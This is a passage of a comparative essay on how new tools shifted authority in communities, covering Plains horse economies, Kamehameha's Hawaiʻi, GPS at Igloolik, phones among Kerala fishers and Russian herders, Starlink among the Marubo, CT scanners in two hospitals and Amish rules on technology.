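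The later wives bore most of the hardship. The Blackfoot used a term meaning "slave wife" for any wife after the third. These women often married very young, owned little, wore poorer clothes and suffered frequent beatings. European men wrote most of the descriptions and tended to think that women should not do heavy work at all, so their remarks about drudgery are less reliable than the evidence of violence against the later wives.

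Raiding also contributed to these large households. It was constant, and it killed so many men that observers put women at 65 to 75 per cent of the population in many northern societies. Even if they exaggerated, there were probably many more women than men. Horses played a part in this too, since most of the raiders were after them.

Herds were a risky basis for a leader's position. *The Horse in Blackfoot Indian Culture* (Ewers, 1955) records advice that Blackfoot tradition attributes to Buffalo Back Fat, a rich chief of the early nineteenth century. He told his family not to put all their wealth in horses, because an enemy could take every one in a night. They should also collect good clothes, weapons and sacred bundles, which they could exchange for horses if they had to start again. Men were also beginning to inherit wealth, and the sons of the very rich were known as *minipoka*, "children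 of plenty".

### Why south and north differed

Climate explains much of why horses were scarcer in the north. Southern grass grew for much of the year and suited the tough Spanish horses, but northern winters starved them. In 1801–02 the Gros Ventre, allies of the Blackfoot, lost 80 to 100 horses to the cold and more than 100 to raiders, which left them with almost none. A family needed about six horses to live as mounted nomads, but in most northern tribes the average household had between one and five. The Piegan, the southernmost Blackfoot, were comparatively rich with ten. Where horses were scarce, a borrower had few other owners to ask, so a lender could set hard terms.

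Latitude mattered less than whether horses could survive the winter. The Crow also lived in the north, but they could winter their horses in sheltered mountain valleys, and their households averaged 15 to 22 horses.

The two regions also sold different things. Southern peoples sold horses, many of them stolen from Spanish and later Mexican ranches, and used hundreds of captives to herd them. Northern peoples sold robes and dried meat to the fur companies, so their rich men needed wives, hunters and skinners from among their own people. Some scholars have argued that southern ranks stayed looser because owners there were obliged to share their horses. But the Kiowa names for rich and poor show that people there were still unequal, and southern captives were worse off than any poor relative.

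Having the most horses did not protect southern leaders for long. Their herds competed with bison for winter grass along the rivers, and by the 1830s there were far fewer bison on the Texas Plains. Hunger and epidemics helped reduce the Comanche from about 20,000 people in the 1820s to fewer than 5,000 in the 1860s. The Lakota, who kept about twenty horses per household, had better hunting for longer and resisted the United States into the late 1870s.

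### One ruler in Hawaiʻi

In Hawaiʻi, Kamehameha kept foreign trade and imported weapons largely in his own hands, and he came much closer to controlling the supply of foreign goods than any Māori chief or Plains leader did. He was one of several rival chiefs in 1782, and by 1810 he ruled all the islands. The most valuable export was sandalwood, which people in China burned as incense. By 1812 American ships were carrying more than 600 tons of it a year to Canton.

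Guns alone cannot explain Kamehameha's success, because his rivals had them too. Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website, describes how one rival, Kalanikupule, won control of Oʻahu in 1794 with guns from an English merchant. The next January, Kalanikupule set out to attack Kamehameha with plenty of firearms and several Western ships. But he had forced the ships' foreign crews to serve him, and they mutinied and drove him off.

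Paul D'Arcy's *Transforming Hawai‘i* (2018) attributes Hawai‘i's unification to a balance of coercion and consent, and of Hawaiian and European influences. Hawaiian chiefs had been fighting for supremacy long before foreign ships came, so Kamehameha did not need to invent the idea of a paramount ruler. Weapons helped him defeat his rivals. After that, foreign captains who wanted sandalwood had to deal with him, and lesser chiefs had fewer chances to arm themselves against him.

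## What happened when the new tool supplied information?

Someone who knows the way home or the price of fish can have lasting power over people who don't. Unlike a borrowed axe or horse, an answer can't be taken back, but people who need answers usually need more later. GPS receivers, mobile phones and satellite internet gave people another source of such information. Of all the tools studied, these are the most similar to AI assistants, although phones mostly carry answers from one person to another.

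In Igloolik, in Arctic Canada, GPS receivers replaced some of what young hunters used to learn from elders. In Kerala, in south India, phones evened out fish prices, but fishermen kept selling through auctioneers who had lent them money. In the Brazilian Amazon, Marubo leaders could not control what young people saw online, but they decided when the internet was on.

### Finding the way at Igloolik

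Inuit hunters from Igloolik travel over sea ice and tundra that can look nearly featureless to a newcomer. They keep their bearings by the wind, the sun and stars, tides and currents, the behaviour of animals and the shape of the snow. The prevailing wind builds hard, tongue-shaped drifts that all point the same way. A hunter who can't see the horizon can hold a straight course by crossing these drifts at a constant angle, provided he can tell them from softer drifts left by a more recent wind.

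Hunters also memorised hundreds of place names, which let them follow directions to places they had never been and tell others over the radio where they were. All this took years to learn, mostly through quiet teaching and practice on the trail, so young hunters spent a long time travelling with people who knew more than they did.

By the mid-1990s, people had begun to worry that less experienced hunters relied too much on snowmobiles and electronic navigation. Young travellers who got lost or stuck sometimes could not describe their position over the radio well enough for experienced hunters to find them. A GPS receiver helps with this by working out its position from satellite signals. It can also show the direction and distance to any stored point, even in fog or darkness.

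A GPS receiver shows a hunter the straight line to his destination, but it doesn't warn him if the line crosses thin ice, a crack, rough ice or open water. He still has to judge whether the weather will hold. Receivers also break and freeze. When that happens, a hunter who has learned only to follow the screen is worse off than a hunter who never had one, because he has probably travelled farther than he would otherwise have dared.

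In *Satellite Culture* (2005), Aporta and Higgs used Igloolik to propose a more general account of what such devices do. They first reviewed the tools Inuit had already made part of their lives, according to *Aporta (2005) GIS, Wayfinding, and the Device Paradigm*, a post on a McGill University class blog. They thought GPS was different because the answer came from a network of satellites and, in words quoted in Popular Science's *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?*, "required no involvement of the traveler with the environment".

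They built on the work of the philosopher Albert Borgmann, according to *Satellite Culture (Indigenous GIS)*, another post on the McGill blog. Borgmann argued that modern devices give people something they want while hiding how it is produced. In his best-known example, a family with a wood stove had to cut wood, carry it in and keep the fire going, and each member had a part in the work. Central heating supplies the warmth without the work, but the family also loses the daily cooperation.

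An argument like Sharp's about borrowing stone axes applies to GPS. A young hunter at Igloolik acted as a junior each time he asked an elder the way or followed him along a trail. With GPS, he needed to do so less often. But the elder lost less authority than a Yir Yoront axe owner did, because the hunter still needed advice about ice and weather.

It is harder to say how much of the change GPS caused. Popular Science reports that many of the residents who knew most about wayfinding were in their seventies or eighties and belonged to the last generation born on the land. Younger people had grown up in a settlement with a school, and would have had fewer chances to learn even without GPS. Some probably bought receivers because they already lacked the skill. The receivers then made traveling without it less dangerous on most days, so their owners had less reason to learn it.

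Worry about young hunters' skills also doesn't show that they had stopped respecting elders. A young man may use GPS to get home and still defer to his grandfather about where to hunt or a family quarrel. To show a wider loss of authority, researchers would have to compare how hunters with and without GPS receivers treated elders in matters other than navigation.

Inuit organisations have since made digital tools of their own. In 2019 the Arctic Eider Society, a charity based in the Inuit community of Sanikiluaq, launched SIKU, an app named after the Inuktitut word for sea ice. Hunters post photographs and notes about ice and animals, using Inuktitut terms, and can view them alongside satellite images. Communities can also use the app to record place names and elders' knowledge. With SIKU, unlike with a GPS receiver, a young hunter can see who found bad ice and where, so elders' names stay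 attached to their advice. But a hunter who can read the advice at home has less reason to travel with the elder who gave it.

### Eleven boats with nobody to sell to

Before mobile phones, fishermen at sea in northern Kerala could not find out sardine prices along the coast. The beach markets opened at about five in the morning and closed by eight, fish spoiled quickly, and fuel was expensive. A boat could usually visit only one market a day, and almost every crew sold at the nearest one.

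*The Digital Provide* (Jensen, 2007) shows how much fishing crews could lose by not knowing where the buyers were. On the morning of 14 January 1997, eleven boats arrived at Badagara beach, found no buyers left and dumped their fish in the sea. At two other beaches within fifteen kilometres, sardines were selling for nearly ten rupees a kilogram, and 27 buyers were about to leave without enough fish. The average boat that day carried 381 kilograms. Jensen estimates that a crew at Badagara missed out on as much as 3,400 rupees (about $94) in profit, after subtracting the cost of fuel to reach the better market.

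Jensen, an economist, had started collecting data before the phones arrived. From September 1996 to May 2001, his team surveyed 300 sardine-fishing units every Tuesday, with twenty units from each of fifteen beaches, half of them large and half small. The phone companies happened to put up their towers in stages, around Kozhikode in early 1997, Kannur in mid-1998 and Kasaragod in May 2000. Jensen could therefore compare beaches that had just gained a signal with beaches that had none. If prices had changed because of the weather or a new state policy, they should have changed in all three regions at once.

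The average gap between the highest and lowest price on a given morning shrank sharply in each region when phones arrived there. Around Kozhikode, it fell from 7.60 rupees a kilogram to 1.86, while in the two regions still without phones it fell by only about one rupee. When Kannur got phones, its gap fell from 7.30 to 1.79, while the gap in Kasaragod, which still had none, rose slightly. Kasaragod's gap then fell from 7.60 to 2.56 when it got phones.

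Before phones, between 5 and 8 per cent of boats failed to sell their catch on an average day. Afterwards practically none did. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8 per cent and consumers paid about 4 per cent less. The largest boats bought phones first, partly because a phone could cost $100, but Jensen thought small boats without phones gained too. When the local catch was heavy, the bigger boats now went elsewhere, which left enough buyers for the small boats.

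Few studies of a new tool are as convincing as Jensen's, because he had measurements from before phones arrived and service started on three separate dates. But he measured prices, which give little evidence of who could tell a fisherman where to sell. Jensen wrote that fishermen with phones carried lists of dozens or even hundreds of buyers and called several from the sea, in effect holding an auction before they landed. By that description, a crew with a phone no longer needed anyone else to find buyers.

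### The men who had lent the money

Srinivasan and Burrell (2015), in *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, describe a different arrangement. They did three months of fieldwork in Kerala in 2012 and recorded 80 formal interviews with fishers, buyers, auctioneers, union members and others. Much of their account concerns Chaliyam, one of the fifteen beaches in Jensen's survey. They accepted his finding about prices and wanted to know how people had used their phones to produce that result.

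They found that crews called an auctioneer and hardly ever called buyers. The auctioneer sold the catch on the beach for a commission. He had usually lent money towards the boat, and in return he had the right to auction whatever it landed on his shore. A fish wholesaler told them, "No boat will directly call the market."

How free a crew was to sell where the price was best depended on how it had paid for its boat. The biggest units used ring-seines, large nets that encircle a whole shoal. Each unit had a crew of 45 to 50 and cost six to seven and a half million rupees, or roughly $107,000 to $134,000. No single lender covered that, so the owners borrowed from several, including some at nearby landing places, so that an auctioneer would know them wherever they sold. Once they had a phone signal, they called around to compare prices.

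Smaller boats used gillnets, which trap fish by the gills. These boats carried four or five people, cost about a tenth as much as a ring-seine unit and typically had one main lender. Kamaluddin, who owned gillnet boats, had sold fish away from Chaliyam only five or six times in the past year, each time because he had been fishing nearer another beach. He said he wouldn't know the agents or the buyers at an unfamiliar landing place and would need someone's help.

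Fishers with small boats kept selling locally partly because of debt and partly because a better price elsewhere would have earned them little. A gillnet boat usually brought in 400 to 500 kilograms, so one extra rupee per kilogram would earn it at most 500 rupees, before fuel. A ring-seine unit could land twenty tonnes on a very good day, and the same extra rupee would earn it 20,000. Many fishers also said they would rather sell quickly at a place they knew and go home to rest.

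Price information was therefore most valuable to people who already had several places to sell. A gillnet owner with one lender gained little from learning that sardines sold for more down the coast. He was in much the same position as the grandfather in the family with one driver would have been with a timetable but no bus. The bus route freed the grandfather from asking for lifts because the bus could take him to the doctor.

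The two studies disagree about whether credit restricted where fishermen could sell. Jensen considered whether fishermen had to sell to whoever had lent them money, and wrote that those in his region reported no such restriction. Srinivasan and Burrell did find such restrictions, and also found buyers who joined together to push prices down. Conditions may have changed in the eleven years between the two studies, as boats became more expensive. Another possible reason is that Jensen described the lender as a buyer, whereas at Chaliyam he was an auctioneer. A fisherman in debt to an auctioneer could truthfully have said that he did not always have to sell to the same buyer.

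### Why fishers did not want to be rid of auctioneers

The auctioneers at Chaliyam arose partly from an earlier effort to weaken middlemen. Financiers used to lend money to boat owners and then buy the catch at whatever price they chose. Fishers put up with this because their fish would spoil, they had no other way to reach customers, and they faced violence if they sold elsewhere. Some merchants also controlled the land that fishers lived on. The financiers' power was close to plain force, and nothing suggests that fishers thought they were entitled to it.

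In the 1980s, fishers formed unions and a federation of cooperatives. Village societies began to lend them money for boats and nets and hired auctioneers to get the best price for their fish. The state government backed societies of its own. Private lenders now had to compete with these societies and with migrants who had come home from the Middle East with savings. By the time phones arrived, boat owners could borrow from several sources, and the auctioneers on the beach earned more when the fish sold for more.

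Phones may even have given these auctioneers more to decide. One who worked for a government-backed society said that when prices were low at his beach, he called boats and told them to land at another port. Crews with a valuable catch called him, and he called the major markets in Kerala before advising them. They could have ignored him, but they had good reason to think he knew more than they did. His authority was based on knowledge, and the phone let him exercise it over boats still at sea as well as on the beach.

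These details disappeared as Jensen's result became famous. Srinivasan and Burrell quote a World Economic Forum report that cited his work as evidence that phones had "reduced the role" of middlemen. They also list commercial services that text prices to farmers and fishers on the assumption that anyone who has a price can act on it. They argue that the gains Jensen measured in Kerala required both the phones and the cooperatives. They had no comparison region with phones but without cooperatives, so they can't say how much each contributed. They have much stronger evidence that the middlemen remained and that many fishers wanted them to.

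Fishers also valued their phones for calling ahead so that someone would be ready to auction the catch, and for calling for help when an engine failed. They used GPS to record where they had found fish and shared the positions with friends and relatives. Jensen had thought such sharing unlikely, because a crew with a good catch had a reason to lie about it.

### Private talk on the tundra

Reindeer herders in the Russian North had been able to talk over long distances since the 1950s, but not in private. Soviet officials had set up radio stations so that farm headquarters could speak to the camps. The connection was poor and available once a day at a fixed time. Anyone who tuned in could listen, and the rules allowed only talk about work.

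Mobile phones reached the herders between 2001 and 2005, often because oil companies wanted a signal at their own sites. Stammler visited the Varandei area, on the Barents Sea, seven months after it got coverage and found that every nomadic household within range already had a phone. He pointed out that herders had previously believed that only shamans could get news privately from a distant place, by sending out their souls.

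Stammler argued that phones would favour equality, whereas snowmobiles had divided rich herders from poor ones in Finland. A phone was cheap, used little power and needed no spare parts. One camp leader thought 250 roubles a month, about seven euros, was enough for urgent calls. Men and women of all ages used phones, and for once young men taught their fathers' generation how to use something. Stammler does not report that their fathers listened to them more on other subjects.

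He expected the main inequality to be between areas with a signal and areas without one. Herders without a signal could in theory use satellite phones, but a three-minute call cost as much as a herder got for a kilogram of meat. Usually the only camps with satellite phones were those given one by the administration, a company or another rich organisation, and the phones' network had poor coverage in the far north.

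Private calls also made some visits less interesting. A herder named Elena told Stammler that when she visited her neighbours there was now nothing to talk about, because they had already exchanged their news by phone. She wasn't complaining, but visits had been one of the main social activities on the tundra, and a traveller who stopped at a camp could expect tea and food partly because he brought news. Stammler thought that if people travelled less, they would also know the land less well, a concern similar to the one about GPS at Igloolik.

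Stammler's own examples show why equal access to phones need not make people equal in other ways. The herding union's headquarters used phones to arrange slaughter dates and meat deliveries with the camps. Before phones arrived, one herder had told him that the great advantage of the tundra was having no boss to say when and how to work. A herder with a phone is easier for a boss to reach. Stammler concluded that phones were probably reducing nomads' freedom, even though city people felt freer with them.

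In October 2007, a herder named Semen found a leaking pipeline and filmed the pool of oil beneath it, describing its size and location. He meant to send the film to the chairman of his cooperative, who would pass it to the oil company. The chairman's phone could not receive it, so the details had to go by voice call. The phone gave Semen better evidence, but the company was hostile to the effort, confiscated the phone and made him delete one of his videos. Yuri Vella, a Forest Nenets activist farther east, had more success, at least in reaching outsiders. He contacted foreign organisations and Russian advocates about his dispute with an oil company, using a signal that the same company had brought to the forest.

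Stammler was writing within a few years of the first phone calls and described his conclusions as preliminary. A decade later, Yaptik found snowmobile drivers carrying news around Yamal, which suggests that phones did not end the need for human messengers.

### Who turns on the internet in a Marubo village?

The Marubo number about 2,000 and live in communal huts along the Ituí River, in the Javari Valley of western Brazil. In September 2023 they began getting fast internet from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service. Enoque Marubo, a community leader, and Flora Dutra, a Brazilian journalist and sociologist, had worked to bring it there.

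404 Media's *'Remote' Amazonian Tribes Have Been Using the Internet for a Long Time* reports that the Marubo had been using the internet, and dealing with its effects, long before Starlink. According to Global News, many already owned phones, which they used in the city or for taking photographs. Starlink brought a fast connection into the villages, so anyone looking for its effects should compare Marubo life after it arrived with the years of occasional access just before.

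The best-known account is The New York Times' *The Internet's Final Frontier*, which the reporter Jack Nicas wrote after visiting in 2024. It opens at a village meeting where teenagers scroll through Instagram during the speeches and men crowd round a phone to watch football while the group's first woman leader is speaking. The scene is weak evidence of a loss of authority, because Nicas had not seen how closely people listened to long speeches before the internet arrived, and the men may have given a woman leader less attention than they would have given a man.

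Marubo people gave the newspaper mixed accounts of the internet. Enoque said it had already saved lives, because villagers could call for help in an emergency. Tsainama Marubo, 73, said everyone had been happy when it came but things had since got worse. She thought young people had become lazy and were learning the ways of white people, but she asked that nobody take the internet away. TamaSay Marubo, the woman leader, said some young people kept up the traditions while others wanted to spend the afternoon on their phones. Some young people talked of travelling the world or finding work elsewhere.

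Enoque admitted that the connection had at first disrupted daily life in a place where people must hunt, fish and plant to eat. The Marubo leaders responded by limiting it to two hours in the morning, five in the evening and all day on Sunday. They could do this because villagers shared the antennas. Turning off an antenna required an authority that nobody had needed before Starlink. The Papago council at Choulik had similarly gained work when it began to decide who could use the village wagon.

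That authority covers when people go online, but not what they see there or whom they talk to. It would also weaken if families got their own antennas. Global News describes bitter disputes among the leaders over whether people should have access at all. The leaders could ration the service, but they depended on SpaceX to supply it, much as snowmobile owners depended on distant fuel suppliers.

### The story that other people told

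Most people who have heard of the Marubo probably know a false version of their story. The Times article listed minors watching pornography among many problems familiar to American households, and reported that one leader said young men were sharing explicit videos in group chats. The entertainment website TMZ turned this into the headline "Elon Musk's Starlink Hookup Leaves A Remote Tribe Addicted To Porn". According to Xataka On, the Times later counted more than 100 websites that published the false claim. Nicas corrected it in a second article, writing "The Marubo people are not addicted to pornography" and adding that he had seen no hint of it in the forest.

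In May 2025 the tribe, Enoque and Dutra sued the Times, TMZ and Yahoo in Los Angeles. They objected to the original article as well as the retellings, because they thought it had portrayed the Marubo as unable to cope with basic exposure to the internet. The reporter, Nicas, wrote that he had spent a week with the tribe, but the lawsuit alleged that he had spent less than 48 hours in the village. According to the Associated Press' *Judge Dismisses Indigenous Amazon Tribe's Lawsuit Against The New York Times* (2025), the plaintiffs thought the connection had done much good, including for emergency medicine and children's education. Enoque and Dutra had a reason to stress its benefits, since they had brought Starlink to the villages, but their account deserves at least as much weight as a short-term visitor's.

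The case also raised the question of who could respond on the Marubo's behalf. TMZ (2025) argued in a court filing that the tribe could not sue for defamation because it was both a large group and a governmental body. It also argued that Enoque, as an elected tribal leader, was a public official and would have to meet a much higher standard of proof. By this argument, Enoque's elected position, which entitled him to speak for his people at home, made it harder for him to defend them in an American court.

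Judge Tiana Murillo heard the case on 15 September 2025 and dismissed the claims against the Times and TMZ the next day (MyNewsLA, 2025). Yahoo had left the case earlier that month. Murillo applied a California law that lets judges dismiss lawsuits over speech on public issues early, unless the plaintiffs show they would probably win. She found that the Times had mentioned only unidentified young men with access to pornography and had not called the tribe addicted. She accepted that some people might reasonably find the coverage insensitive or disparaging, but said she did not need to decide whether it was.

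The plaintiffs had asked for at least $180 million from each defendant. Their lawyer, N. Micheli Quadros, said after the ruling that they would decide whether to continue in the California courts or turn to international human rights bodies. The dismissal appears to be the latest ruling in the case.

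## Why did the same kind of tool weaken authority in one place and strengthen it in another?

Steel axes weakened older Yir Yoront men's authority over their wives and sons, while Siane big-men gained from the same kind of axe by giving it away. Snowmobiles widened the gap between rich and poor herders in Finland but changed little on the Russian tundra. Since the tools were much alike, the different outcomes must depend at least partly on how the tools arrived and what people had relied on their leaders for.

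| Case | Who controlled supply | What the old authority rested on | Who adopted first | Cost to keep running | What happened to authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagon, Choulik | US government's agent | Custom (headman and council) | The headman | Work on a road | Council had more to decide |
| Steel axes, Yir Yoront | Anglican mission | Scarce axes, trading partners, ritual | Women, young men and others the missionaries favoured | Almost nothing | Older men lost some, by Sharp's account; men at Edward River later owned the axes |
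| Steel axes and shells, Siane | Exchange partners nearer the Europeans | Gifts and oratory | Big-men | Almost nothing | Big-men gained for a time |
| Pearl shells, Mount Hagen | Europeans with aircraft | Scarce shells | Anyone selling food or labour | Nothing | Big-men lost their monopoly and more men competed |
| Snowmobiles, northern Finland | Foreign makers, local dealers | Herds, skill, posts in herding associations | Wealthy, influential herders | High (petrol, parts) | Large owners gained; some small owners gave up |
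| Snowmobiles, Russian tundra | Soviet farms and planners | State posts, reindeer | Work teams and households | High (scarce fuel) | Little recorded change |
| Snowmobiles, Arctic Canada | Distant manufacturers | Hunting skill | Mostly wage earners | High (petrol, repairs) | Full-time hunters lost an advantage; effect on standing unclear |
| Muskets, Māori | Foreign ships, then chiefs near harbours | Descent, success in war | Ngāpuhi | Powder, repairs, replacements | Harbour chiefs gained until rivals armed |
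| Foreign weapons, Hawaiʻi | Foreign traders, then mostly Kamehameha | Chiefly rank, force | Several rival chiefs | Ammunition | One ruler over all the islands |
| Horses, Great Plains | Spanish herds, then Native breeders and traders | Varied; harvests in farming villages | Mostly southern peoples | Winter grass, herding | Men with large herds gained |
| GPS, Igloolik | Makers and satellite operators | Skill in finding the way | Unclear; less experienced hunters relied on it most | Batteries, repairs | Young hunters needed elders less for directions; wider effect unmeasured |
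| Mobile phones, Kerala | Phone companies | Credit, knowledge of markets | Owners of the largest boats | Call charges | Auctioneers kept their place |
| Starlink, Marubo | SpaceX | Custom and election | Whole villages, through a leader | Service fees | Leaders gained control of the hours, amid disputes |

### Patterns and exceptions

Leaders who got the new tool first usually kept their authority or gained more, as did the headman at Choulik, the Siane big-men, the influential herders of Utsjoki and the Ngāpuhi chiefs. Where juniors, or anyone with vegetables to sell, could get it directly, the people who used to supply it lost authority. But getting the tool early was not always enough. Kalanikupule had guns and ships when he set out against Kamehameha, but his foreign crews mutinied. In Kerala, the owners of the biggest boats had phones first, yet the auctioneers they dealt with kept their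 position.

The auctioneers kept their authority partly because fishers relied on them for loans, which a phone could not provide. Authority tended to weaken when the new tool supplied what people used to ask for, such as shells at Hagen or directions at Igloolik. Edward River fits this pattern less well, because women there borrowed axes from the men who owned them even though steel was no longer scarce. Custom can apparently keep people asking for a tool after the scarcity has ended.

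A tool's running costs are a better guide to who will get richer than to whom people will obey. High costs helped people who already had money or animals to spare, as in Finland and at Pond Inlet, but not on the Russian tundra, where households often owned snowmobiles jointly and could fall back on reindeer. Cheap tools didn't reliably make people more equal either, since the Siane big-men gained from axes that cost almost nothing to keep.

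Dependence on outsiders is the most consistent pattern. Every community except the horse peoples of the Plains had to go back to outsiders for more of the tool or for what they needed to keep it working. A local gatekeeper could benefit from this only while he kept his rivals away from the supplier. Hongi did so for a few years, and Kamehameha did so for much longer.

Relying heavily on these patterns would be a mistake, because they can't be tested on the same cases they were drawn from. Supply, the basis of the old authority, first adopters and running costs are four possible explanations. Even if each could take only two values, there would be sixteen combinations and only thirteen cases. Someone looking for a rule that fits all thirteen will nearly always find one. A fair test would be to predict the outcome of a new case before learning it, as the students who used Spicer's casebook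 had to.

Some of the contrasts may not be real. *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (2025), a review that draws its examples from education research, warns that many reported differences in an effect between groups were false or exaggerated. Education researchers can at least compare test scores, but a claim that authority fell in one village and rose in another is usually based on two fieldworkers' judgements.

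### Did the tools do it?

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) made a careful case for technological determinism. He started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. Heilbroner argued that machinery shapes working life in two ways. It requires workers with particular skills at particular places and times. A craftsman with a hand-mill could work at home when he liked, but steam-mill workers had to be at the factory while the engine ran. Machinery also requires supervision, and more of it as production becomes more complex.

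Heilbroner admitted this fell short of Marx's claim, since the Soviet Union called itself socialist and had much the same industrial technology as capitalist countries. He thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had said the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. He called for a "soft determinism", a phrase he took from the philosopher William James.

Soft determinism fits these cases quite well. Snowmobiles need petrol and muskets need powder wherever people use them, but the tools don't determine who bears the burden of supplying them. That burden fell on individual herders at Utsjoki, often on households in Yamal, and largely on Hongi's captives at the Bay of Islands.

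*Does Technology Drive History?* (MIT Press, 1994) is an essay collection that reprints Heilbroner's article beside several critics. Brian Martin's review of it remarks that hardly any historian of technology accepts strict determinism, the view that artefacts cause social practices. According to the publisher, historians who study where technologies come from generally conclude that technologies are social products, open to democratic control. Societies that receive a tool from outside have less control than this implies. The Yir Yoront and the Skolts had no part in designing the axes or snowmobiles they received and could only decide what to do with them.

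A rival explanation holds that missions, colonial rule, disease, settlement and markets caused most of the change in authority, and that the tool was only the most visible factor. Heilbroner himself warned against crediting a tool with changes that had other causes. He quoted S. C. Gilfillan, a writer on invention, who mocked engineers for saying that the typewriter had brought women into offices, when Japan also had women office workers who got practically no help from typewriters.

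A good deal of evidence supports this rival explanation. Managers who allocated houses and wages took over public decisions at Edward River. Young people at Igloolik grew up in a settlement with a school, and the Skolts had lost Suenjel before snowmobiles reached Finland. Disease probably killed more Māori than the wars did.

But the new goods sometimes came well before the other changes. Siane weddings and bride-prices grew during the twelve years before government patrols reached most of the area. In Kerala, price gaps closed in one region after another as the phone towers went up, although this is evidence about prices, not authority. On balance, tools explain fairly well the narrow changes in who asks whom for what, but conquest, settlement and government better explain how communities lost control of their land and public life.

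Muskets are an exception because they changed who held land. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion by others. Māori communities bought muskets for the same reason. When each group must arm or flee, the tool spreads across a whole region, regardless of any one community's customs. Determinism therefore looks more convincing for New Zealand as a whole than for a single village.

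### Why the tool's share is hard to measure

Sharp and Bliss admitted they could not separate a tool's effects from those of everything else that arrived with it. Separating them is hardest when the same people brought the tool and the other changes, as the missionaries did at the Mitchell River.

People's reasons for choosing a tool were also related to what happened after they adopted it. If the hunters at Igloolik who bought GPS receivers already lacked the skill to find their way, comparing them with hunters who had no receivers would make the loss of skill caused by GPS look larger than it was.

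Even with perfect records, we can't always say what share of the damage a tool did, because it may have done harm only in combination with something else. Suppose a Skolt herder had 85 reindeer and sold ten to pay for running his snowmobile, which left him with 75. Finland subsidised only owners with at least 80, so he lost his subsidy and gave up herding. Without the snowmobile he would have kept the subsidy, and without the threshold he might have managed on 75 animals.

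### The cases nobody wrote up

Anthropologists seldom study villages where a new tool changed little. Stammler's account of how little the snowmobile changed on the Russian tundra is unusual, and he gathered the evidence while studying other things. Spicer wanted his casebook to help people avoid unexpected results, so he had a reason to prefer cases that had surprised someone. Dramatic stories such as Sharp's are also retold most widely, which narrows the selection further.

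Some observers also arrived expecting a collapse. Rowlands argues in *The remnants of a Stone Age people* that colonial-era anthropologists and collectors in Australia relied on conclusions about race and technology that Europeans had reached by the mid-nineteenth century. Sharp knew the people he described far better than most collectors, but he too thought their system was fragile.

Selective reporting can greatly distort the published record. Suppose a hundred communities adopt a new tool and authority shifts noticeably in ten of them. Researchers write up eight of those ten, and two of the ninety where little happened. The published cases would show a shift in eight out of ten communities, when the true figure was one in ten. So the thirteen cases can't show how often a new tool changes authority. They are more useful for asking why authority rose in some places and fell in others, since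 both outcomes were striking enough for someone to record.

### Two hospitals and one kind of scanner

Ideally, a researcher would watch the same tool arrive in two similar places. Stephen Barley came close with CT scanners, which combine X-rays taken from many angles into images of slices through the body. In *Technology as an occasion for structuring* (1986), he asked how the scanners would affect relations between radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images, and technologists, who operate the machines. He followed both groups in two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban, from before the scanners arrived until nearly nine months after they came into use. He sorted their conversations into recurring types and calculated what share of the operating decisions the radiologists made.

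*A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) describes his results in detail. Suburban started with one radiologist and two technologists who knew CT, and two technologists who did not. The radiologist explained what he wanted, the technologists proved competent, and by the end of the third week they were beginning to solve problems together. Then five radiologists with no CT experience began to take turns in the unit. Technologists had to teach them without appearing to, and radiologists even asked technologists about disease, which was the doctors' own subject. The radiologists, anxious about making a serious mistake, blamed technologists for the machine's faults and eventually withdrew to their office, leaving the technologists to make the routine scanning decisions alone.

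At Urban, the two radiologists who launched the unit knew more about CT than its eight technologists, who came from X-ray and other kinds of imaging. The radiologists gave orders without reasons, contradicted themselves and took over the controls. The technologists saw no pattern in the orders, so they kept asking what to do, and the radiologists concluded that they weren't trying to learn. After four weeks the radiologists began staying away to make the technologists more independent, but the technologists went to the office to ask their questions, and some got sarcastic answers. About two weeks later the radiologists came back.

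Technologists at Urban made a noticeable share of the decisions only after two staff changes. The hospital moved out the four technologists the doctors thought least competent, and radiologists new to CT began to rotate in. These radiologists asked for help more readily than those at Suburban had, and they stayed to guide the scans.

Barley attributed the difference to each department's history and to who knew what. Black and colleagues turned his account into a mathematical model in which people gain knowledge by doing the work. They concluded that a hospital would benefit soonest if doctors and technologists had similar expertise in operating the scanner. In another paper, Barley proposed that a machine first changes people's tasks, then how they deal with one another, and eventually the organisation's wider network of relationships. The changes Sharp described after the axes arrived follow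 much the same order, from chopping wood to borrowing to the dry-season ceremonies.

The statistics behind the contrast are less secure. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, re-analysed Barley's figures on who made the decisions. Barley had fitted straight lines to raw proportions, which can mislead because a proportion can't go above 100 per cent or below zero. Hunter used an arcsine transformation, which stretches out differences near those limits, and fitted a curve. He also divided the period into phases differently. With these changes, the two departments no longer differed in how fast they had handed decisions to technologists, or in how many phases this took.

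Hunter's result doesn't contradict Barley's observations of quarrels and secret lessons, but it suggests that both hospitals were changing in the same direction. The scanner may have caused this, since whoever operates it makes many small decisions, and so may the staffing, since both hospitals brought in radiologists who didn't know CT. Two hospitals are too few to tell. Their staffs also differed from the start in who knew what, so Barley wasn't comparing only the events that followed.

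### How the Amish decide about a telephone

The hospital staff had to work out their new positions one scan at a time. Amish churches, by contrast, decide together whether and where their members may use a tool, though sometimes only after people have been using it for years. The Amish are Christians who travel by horse and buggy. According to Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand*, more than 300,000 of them lived in the United States and eastern Canada in 2015, in nearly 2,200 church districts of about sixteen to twenty households each.

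Each district has an Ordnung, a set of rules that is almost always unwritten, and members review it twice a year before communion. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop cannot decide for the church, but he manages the agenda, so he can delay a change or let one come in gradually.

Amish churches worry particularly about tools that remove the need to rely on others in the community, according to Amish America's *Do Amish use technology?* Many therefore let members use some things they may not own. A man may hire a driver but not buy a car, a rule that deliberately keeps him dependent on others for rides. Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?* gives the example of an employee who may use a computer at a non-Amish workplace but not own one at home.

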